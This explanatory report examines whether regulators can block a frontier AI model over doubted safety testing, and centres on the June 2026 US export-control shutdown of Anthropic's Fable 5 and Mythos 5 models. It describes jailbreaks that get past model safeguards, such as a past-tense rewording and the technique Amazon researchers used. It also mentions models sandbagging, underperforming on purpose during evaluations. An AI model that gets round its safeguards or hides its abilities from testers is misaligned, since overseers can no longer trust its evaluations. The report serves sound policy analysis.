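# Can regulators block the release of a frontier AI model when they doubt its safety testing but cannot prove harm?

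## What does it mean to block a model, and how does doubt differ from proof of harm?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Such models can write and repair software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Until recently, the companies alone decided when to release a model. Governments now want a say, partly because a model that helps people find flaws in the systems they maintain can also help thieves find those flaws.

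A release makes a model available outside the company that developed it. A block is any official act that stops, delays, narrows or reverses a release. The difficult case is when officials doubt a developer's safety testing but cannot show that the model has caused an injury, and perhaps cannot show that it will.

Whether regulators can block a model when they doubt its safety testing but cannot prove harm depends on the country and the legal tool. Two agencies in the same government can have quite different powers over the same model, and a power written for another purpose may reach further than one written for AI.

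In the United States, the Commerce Department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). It is small, and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with their developers' consent.

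### How a model reaches the public

A model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce them. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers people prefer. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with a chat window, web access, filters and other components the product needs.

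An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are fixed sets of scored questions. In others, known as red-teaming, people attack the model and adapt as they go. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests, and put others around the model, such as a filter on requests and answers. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it can be very simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewriting a harmful request in the past tense got past a model's safety training.

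Testing therefore happens throughout development, and there is no single final examination for an inspector to attend. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that any dangerous properties will probably arise during training. An agency whose powers begin at release can act only after the model exists.

*Beyond Release* (2025) treats release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open systems, and Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access. For a regulator, four arrangements cover most cases.

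| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Yes, though no release has taken place |
| Trusted partners | Selected companies or agencies | Yes, by closing their accounts, if the weights stay with the developer |
| Public hosted service | Anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface | Yes, for everyone at once |
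| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the files | No |

A block on release does not stop a company from using the model internally. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading developers have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public.

Developers now commonly limit access to models with strong hacking skills to trusted partners. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

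In a hosted service, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can fix the model, restrict it or switch it off. Anthropic switched off two new models in June 2026 after a US government order (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). OpenAI once said it preferred hosted access because it could not predict what people would do with its models, and could not adjust access to an openly released model that turned out to have harmful uses.

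Published weights are harder to withdraw than a hosted model. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which deters casual misuse, but anyone who has kept a copy can run it or pass it on. They can run it without the hosted product's filters, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. For this reason, developers have sometimes released weights in stages. The forum post *Staged release* recounts how OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, over nine months in 2019, starting with weaker versions and looking for problems between releases. For hosted models, "staged release" now loosely means starting with few users and adding more.

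Even the reversible arrangements cannot undo what happened while the model was available. After a hosted model is switched off, users still have the instructions it gave them and know about the software flaws it found. Another developer may also have trained a smaller model on its answers. Bengio and colleagues note that this technique, distillation, can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights stay private.

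### The forms a block can take

The simplest way to block a model is to refuse to approve it. This requires pre-approval, a rule that forbids release until an authority agrees, as with new medicines. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discuss licences for deploying frontier models, and possibly for developing them, as one option. Another is a supervisor with power to identify and punish breaches of safety standards. If the agency does nothing, the developer cannot release the model under a licensing rule but can under supervision.

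A delay postpones a release without forbidding it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary framework of this kind, in which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing. A developer that waits even 30 days risks losing customers to a rival that does not.

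An agency can also allow a release but limit who can use the model. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI would offer its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the administration had approved. A recall comes after people have begun using the model. It can work almost immediately if the model runs on a hosted service, but hardly at all if its weights have been published.

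A developer can release a model and pay the fine, so a fine effectively blocks release only when the expected penalty is larger than the expected profit. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

The last form is informal pressure, which is the hardest to identify because there may be no legal act to examine. The restriction on GPT-5.6 began as a request, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that the voluntary testing programme is in practice an involuntary preapproval regime, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. A White House official, however, told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because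 a company can wait for informal approval even when no statute requires it.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a guest at a party asks to borrow the host's car. The burden of proof determines whether the host must show that the guest has been drinking or the guest must show that they are sober. The standard of proof determines how strong the case must be. The smell of wine might be enough, or the host might need a breath test result over the limit.

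If neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends only on who has the burden of proof. For example, a host who has taken a guest's car keys must return them if the host has to prove the guest is drunk, but can keep them if the guest has to prove he is sober.

Either the agency must show that a frontier model is unsafe or the developer must show that it is safe. A developer might try to show this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. But Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A very high standard of proof could therefore keep every frontier model off the market if developers had to meet it, but if agencies had to meet it, nearly every model could get through until somebody was hurt.

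### Three kinds of doubt

"We doubt the safety testing" can describe three situations, and they call for different remedies.

In one case, the tests show danger: the model has, for example, written working attack code or given a novice usable help with a pathogen. This still doesn't prove harm, because a laboratory result may not hold for real users who face safeguards and practical obstacles. The agency also has to consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. If a rival's published model gives the same help, blocking the new one may achieve little. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that many small additions to risk can add up to a large one.

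In another case, the tests are inadequate. The developer ran them and the agency saw nothing alarming in the results, but the tests could not have found the danger even if it were there. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to take this possibility seriously. Benchmarks often fail to measure the skill they are supposed to measure. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their abilities when evaluated, which is known as sandbagging. A red team that finds nothing may have lacked time or access. The natural remedy is better testing, and a block makes most sense as a way to allow time for it.

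Developers themselves have acted on doubt without proof of harm. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards when they released them. This was a middle course between ignoring the doubt and treating it as a finding of danger.

An agency may also doubt a model's safety because the developer will not show it the test results. Those results may be excellent evidence that the model is safe or alarming evidence that it is not, and the agency cannot tell which. Voluntary access only partly solves this problem. Earlier agreements gave the US standards agency NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they did not cover every frontier developer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Access to a model is also different from access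 to the developer's own records of what went wrong with it. The obvious remedy is disclosure, and a threat to block the model is mainly a way to get it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about which model properties would be dangerous and how to measure them. Two competent officials could therefore read the same complete test record and disagree about whether it shows danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce that uncertainty.

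### The two errors

An agency that decides before harm has occurred can err by blocking a safe model or by allowing a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues call the general predicament the "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Wrongly blocking a model is also harder to discover than wrongly allowing one, which may eventually cause visible damage. If a safe model is never released, there is little chance to show that it was safe, and the people it would have helped do not know that they lost anything.

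The standard of proof for blocking a model is affected by how bad each of two errors would be, passing a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, D the loss from passing it if it is dangerous, and B the loss from blocking it if it is safe. Blocking has the lower expected loss when p × D > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + D). If the loss from passing a dangerous model would be 19 times the loss from blocking a safe one, the threshold is a 5% chance of danger. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%.

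The numbers are invented, and an agency that cannot see the tests has little basis for any value of p. But under the formula, one standard of proof may not suit every release, because B and D vary. A short delay has a smaller B than a permanent ban, so weaker evidence can justify it. Publishing the weights raises D, because nobody can correct a mistaken release later. It can also raise B, because open weights let researchers and poorer institutions study and adapt models they could not afford to train.

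## Has a government ever forced a frontier model offline over doubts about its safeguards?

In June 2026, the US government forced two Anthropic models offline. Officials had learned that researchers could get past the safeguards on one of them, and took about a day to decide that they would rather risk blocking the models unnecessarily than risk harm by leaving them available. They lifted the block eighteen days later, after Anthropic had added a filter against the one technique the researchers had used.

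### Three days in public

Anthropic began sharing an earlier Mythos model with outsiders in April 2026. The model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into a working attack, so the company limited access to its Project Glasswing partners, who would use it to repair their own systems. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the partner list began with 12 American companies and then grew by about 40. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One of the 50 was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust in Anthropic. The National Security Agency was pressing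 for emergency export controls before the public version came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The order therefore had supporters in government before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had yet applied. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and intervene when they look dangerous. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, for example, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, would answer instead.

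The government knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks at once. It is less clear whether officials agreed to the release, and the two accounts of their position both come from Anthropic's side. A person close to the company told Reuters that it had received the government's approval, in a report the Miami Herald ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that the government had not objected.

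Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon were testing Fable themselves. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. The researchers found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, though the order that followed covered only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

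Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a phone call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Either way, Anthropic left the models running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline. President Trump had signed off on the restriction, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

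Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a single company needs a licence for a named export. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered foreign users living there and Anthropic's foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to the Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

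Americans could still lawfully use Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### A grave flaw or a routine task?

The fullest public statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers and used to be the White House's "AI czar". In a post on X on 13 June, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got through the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He described the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw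 or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration acted "reluctantly".

Sacks advises the administration and had publicly accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the previous October. His account may also be largely second-hand, since Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes him introducing it as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute at the time. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order, although the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order.

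Anthropic's evidence also needs care, because the company had the most to lose. On the night of the shutdown, it said that it had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement did not mention. When Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

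If these results are right, what Amazon demonstrated added almost no risk. But they do not show what Fable would have done if someone had used the technique on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Outsiders could do little to check this, because only one outside expert is known to have read Amazon's report.

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the risk depends mainly on how powerful a model is behind its safeguards. A flaw in those safeguards is alarming if it might later let something dangerous through, even if it has let through only something trivial so far. Anthropic judged the flaw by what it had already let through. The two sides could therefore have agreed on everything in Amazon's report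 and still disagreed about switching Fable off.

The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security specialist who has held two government advisory roles. She thought the researchers had asked for help that ordinary defenders need, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. She also argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the supposed flaw, and that trying would make the model worse at defence (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*).

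Moussouris had the advantage of having read the report, but Anthropic had asked her to review it. An unnamed source said that administration officials considered her a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer might have contributed to the order.

Moussouris and about 100 other security professionals also signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. They argued that Fable was not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that withdrawing it hurt defenders while Chinese models were improving. Some signatories worked for Google and Nvidia, which had access to Mythos through Glasswing. The signatories' expertise is relevant, but most could judge Amazon's findings only from secondhand accounts.

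Amazon's role is harder to judge. It stood to lose money if the government damaged Anthropic, so it was less likely to raise a frivolous alarm. But it may have sincerely overestimated the danger, and it would not discuss its conversations with officials.

Someone could reject the government's evidence and still think Anthropic should have complied sooner. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but still held that Anthropic should have taken Fable down and that the White House needs the power to demand this when it has a good reason. This view has some merit, since a company can pause a hosted model for a few days while officials present their evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the whole affair. But Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow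 jailbreak and no date by which a pause would end.

### The worry about foreign spies

Lutnick's letter was based on a somewhat different worry. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He gave no facts to support this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that he cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet restricted access for foreign nationals of every country. The essay adds that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

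The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and feared the group might copy its abilities through distillation. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak, and that the company already blocked its products inside China. Both accounts could be true, since officials may not have told the company everything they suspected. Unauthorised access was also plausible, as Tom's Hardware notes that outsiders had used information from a data breach to reach the restricted model in April.

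The two worries call for different remedies. A stricter customer list could help keep spies off Mythos, and a better filter could make Fable harder to jailbreak, but neither would address the other problem. The eventual settlement included both a list and a filter.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts quoted by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had already said that it suspected no developer could provide perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and many security experts agreed. If the government had held to this demand, it would have kept Fable off the market indefinitely, along with every comparable model it tested the same way.

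On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter, in which he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

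Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first, while Fable remained offline. This order makes sense because the government had vetted the organisations receiving Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. In *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) took Fable's continued restriction as a sign that officials remained wary of wide access even with Anthropic's limits in place. They also reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

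Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that any output it misses is too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, not to jailbreaks in general, and gives little idea of how Fable would handle a method nobody has reported yet. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, so Opus 4.8 answers some harmless requests from users who chose Fable. Moussouris was therefore right that blocking the technique would make Fable less useful for ordinary work, but wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block it.

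CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reported that it reviewed them before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is summarising a judgement in its own favour, so its account deserves less weight than a report from CAISI would. But if the summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that another part of the same department had found inadequate on 12 June. Both views can be right, since a very strong safeguard can still have a hole, but then officials had to decide how large a hole they could accept.

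Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It would give the government expanded early access to any model that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, together with the model's safeguards, and lend staff to help with the tests.
- It would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards it built in response.
- It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research with the government.
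- It would work with the government and other developers towards a shared but voluntary standard for security and testing.

Separately, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

It is hard to tell which of these changes persuaded officials. The classifier addressed the complaint about the jailbreak, while early access gave the government something it had wanted anyway. Some access was still missing after the restriction was formally lifted, as Anthropic was coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could have Mythos 5 back. That may be why S&P Global (2026) still described the restriction as "partially reversed" in mid-July.

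### What the head of BIS told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July for a hearing on his budget. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and for 370 more enforcement positions, because the staff had more cases than they could handle. He did not mention Anthropic in the statement and discussed the order only in answer to questions. S&P Global gives a detailed account of that exchange.

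Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about reports that Jassy had complained to the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny them. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of how risky it would be to let the model spread. A call could still have prompted that evaluation, but the call took place on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday, which left very little time for a new evaluation.

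Jayapal then pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis. Kessler replied that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models. He added that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". His answer leaves open whether CAISI had examined Amazon's technique before Lutnick signed the letter and, if so, what it had found. The only CAISI verdict on Fable's safeguards that has become public is the favourable one Anthropic reported afterwards.

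Other departments also had not reviewed the order before Anthropic lost its permission to export. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments examine the application alongside BIS. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter did not need their formal agreement, and that BIS did not necessarily put such letters through the same process. The shorter process is useful in an emergency, but it removes a stage at which someone from another department might have asked what weaker models could do.

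Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but wondered whether the government could make the next developer come forward. The framework in the President's June order is voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path the order laid out. He was describing the Anthropic case as a warning to other developers, and a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing would presumably take it as one.

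Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of through transparent rules that applied to all of them. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, also questioned the agency's approach, asking whether Congress should scrutinise its policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

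### No published test

Officials got both models offline less than five hours after sending a letter. Neither that letter, as reporters described it, nor Sacks's account alleged that anyone had used Fable in an attack. Officials did not have to persuade Anthropic or a judge that the danger was real before the order took effect. Once Anthropic had complied, it had no published account of what would get the order lifted.

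Four members of the House, two from each party, had tried to obtain one while the models were still down. In a letter of 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked Lutnick twelve questions. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had judged every developer's models by the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria would end the licence requirement, and who in the administration would decide. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented.

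Without such criteria, other developers had to rely on hints. The official who spoke to Axios had said that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, but nobody has defined that level, so a company cannot easily tell whether its model has reached it. The settlement is not much more useful as a precedent. It suggests that a developer can satisfy the government by blocking a reported technique over 99% of the time, but it does not show whether 90% would have been enough, or whether the government would have accepted the same filter without the accompanying promises.

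Kessler told the July hearing that the order was a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Asked whether the administration would publish rules for evaluating frontier models, he said "I think that's going to happen", Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. Three months later, the Pentagon official Emil Michael was still recommending export controls to rein in AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

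## Did US law allow the June 2026 order, and could a court have stopped it?

Parts of the June order probably went beyond what US law allows, but a court would have found it hard to stop. The Commerce Department used its power to control exports, and it is doubtful that a foreigner who types a question into a hosted model receives an export. But Congress has exempted export controls from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. One company sued anyway, then dropped the case when the models became available again.

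### What the law treats as an export

Export controls limit which goods, software and know-how may leave a country and who may have them. The main American statute for civilian items with military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its text in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States "in any manner". It also exports technology or source code by releasing them to a "foreign person" inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an Ohio toolmaker shows controlled blueprints to a French engineer on its staff, the law treats this much as if the company had sent them to France. Citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are not foreign persons.

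BIS implements the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. It normally controls an item by putting it on a public list, but the Act also lets it send a single company an "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

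The breadth of the June letter was new. Lutnick required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The penalties gave Anthropic a strong reason to comply before contesting the order. Anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Act also sets civil fines of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation.

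### The two provisions Lutnick cited

One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including through "interim controls" such as a notice to a single company. But the provision covers only technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments. The departments must consider what other countries are developing and whether a control would work, and give the public a chance to comment.

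Only three days passed between Fable's release and the letter, so the public cannot have commented on Fable itself. The wording makes it difficult for Commerce to argue that "interim" lets it act first and finish the process later, because even the interim controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to" that process. In an 18 June letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the process and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority to bypass it.

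Lutnick's other ground, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), was the better choice for an emergency because it needs no public comment. The rule, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. But the rule applies only to exports of items that the regulations cover, so Commerce had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

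### Is a hosted model "technology"?

The Act says that technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit this definition most clearly, so the order had its strongest legal basis as a control on weights. That control was also the least helpful, because users of a hosted model never receive the weights. A control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that these might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

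Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. The law firm Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 had covered weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also notes that information counts as technology only if it is necessary for some item, but Lutnick did not identify the item.

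Commerce could instead call a model software, which the Act also covers, but it would then have to explain how a user receives software that never leaves Anthropic's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the regulations exempt software that has already spread widely. If letting the public chat with a model counts as handing it over, Anthropic had arguably handed Fable to everyone on 9 June, and the exemption might apply. If it does not, there was no export to license. The exemption argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

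### Is answering a prompt an export?

If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to find the bug in a file, the request goes to a computer in the United States, where the model runs and sends back text. The programmer never sees the weights or the source code, so the answer is the only thing that could have been exported.

The government would have an even harder case against a Canadian programmer's use of the model in Boston, because nothing needs to leave the country. Commerce would have to show a deemed export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* applies that term to technology and source code, "but not object code". Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version a computer runs. A company can therefore give a foreign colleague in Boston a working program without making a deemed export, so it would be odd if letting the colleague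 use a program on the company's own computer counted as one.

There must also be a "release". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Release* says this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one in speech or writing. According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough, because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

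In response to companies' questions about cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2026, Anthropic had to switch off two models because it could not check its customers' nationality.

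A 2011 opinion dealt with cloud providers' own staff. According to a conference slide by Burns (2013), it meant that foreign IT staff were no problem, because the provider was not an exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned an online store whose customers ran programs without downloading them. BIS again found no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without saying when.

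These opinions help Anthropic but do not settle the matter, because BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The 2009 opinion concerned providers that supply computing power and cannot see which programs their customers run. Anthropic supplies the program itself, which generates the answers. An answer explaining how to break into a server is more like a consultant's advice than an hour on a rented computer. Still, companies had relied on the opinions for years, and BIS had not withdrawn the 2009 one by August 2026, according to the consultancy Timewell.

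Congress has also acted as though the law did not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority. This is weak evidence, because members may have voted for the bill simply to remove doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018.

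### The government's best replies

Commerce could argue that giving users access to a model amounts to releasing it, because rivals can use distillation to copy the model's abilities if they send it enough prompts. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. An engineer can sometimes do this with much effort, yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code as a release of the source code. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because BIS chose to write that exclusion and has written nothing similar about distillation. A simpler objection is that distillation requires an enormous number of answers. The risk of distillation might justify controls on customers who send prompts in bulk, but it does not explain why a Canadian may not ask about a single bug.

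Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some of the answers may themselves be technology. If the regulations control a hacking tool and Fable gives a foreign user instructions for building one, those instructions could be information necessary to develop a controlled item. This argument would not require stretching the word "release", because Anthropic plainly sends the answer to the user.

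However, most answers contain no controlled technology. Commerce would have to argue that banning all of them was a justified precaution because Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the few that do. The doubts about Fable's safeguards matter legally because, if the filters worked, there would be little controlled technology to export and the case for a total ban would be weak. But Lutnick did not make this argument in the letter. He mentioned neither particular outputs nor the controlled items they might help someone develop. The Harvard essay also objects that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential access.

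BIS could also have avoided the dispute about exports by relying on its controls on services. It said in 2009 that a service may need a licence even when it exports nothing, if the provider knows the service will directly assist certain weapons programmes. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added controls on Americans' activities connected with certain military-intelligence uses. A hosted model fits a rule about services much better than one about shipments. But such a rule concerns help for particular foreign bodies, so it would have been a poor basis for cutting off access worldwide.

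### Can a rule about China and Russia cover Canadians?

Even if answering a prompt counts as an export, the military-intelligence rule names only certain countries, but Lutnick's order covered nationals of every foreign country. His best defence is the risk of "diversion", since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account under a Canadian name or pay a Canadian to ask the questions. If Anthropic could not tell who its users were, a licence requirement for China alone might have stopped only those officers who disclosed their nationality.

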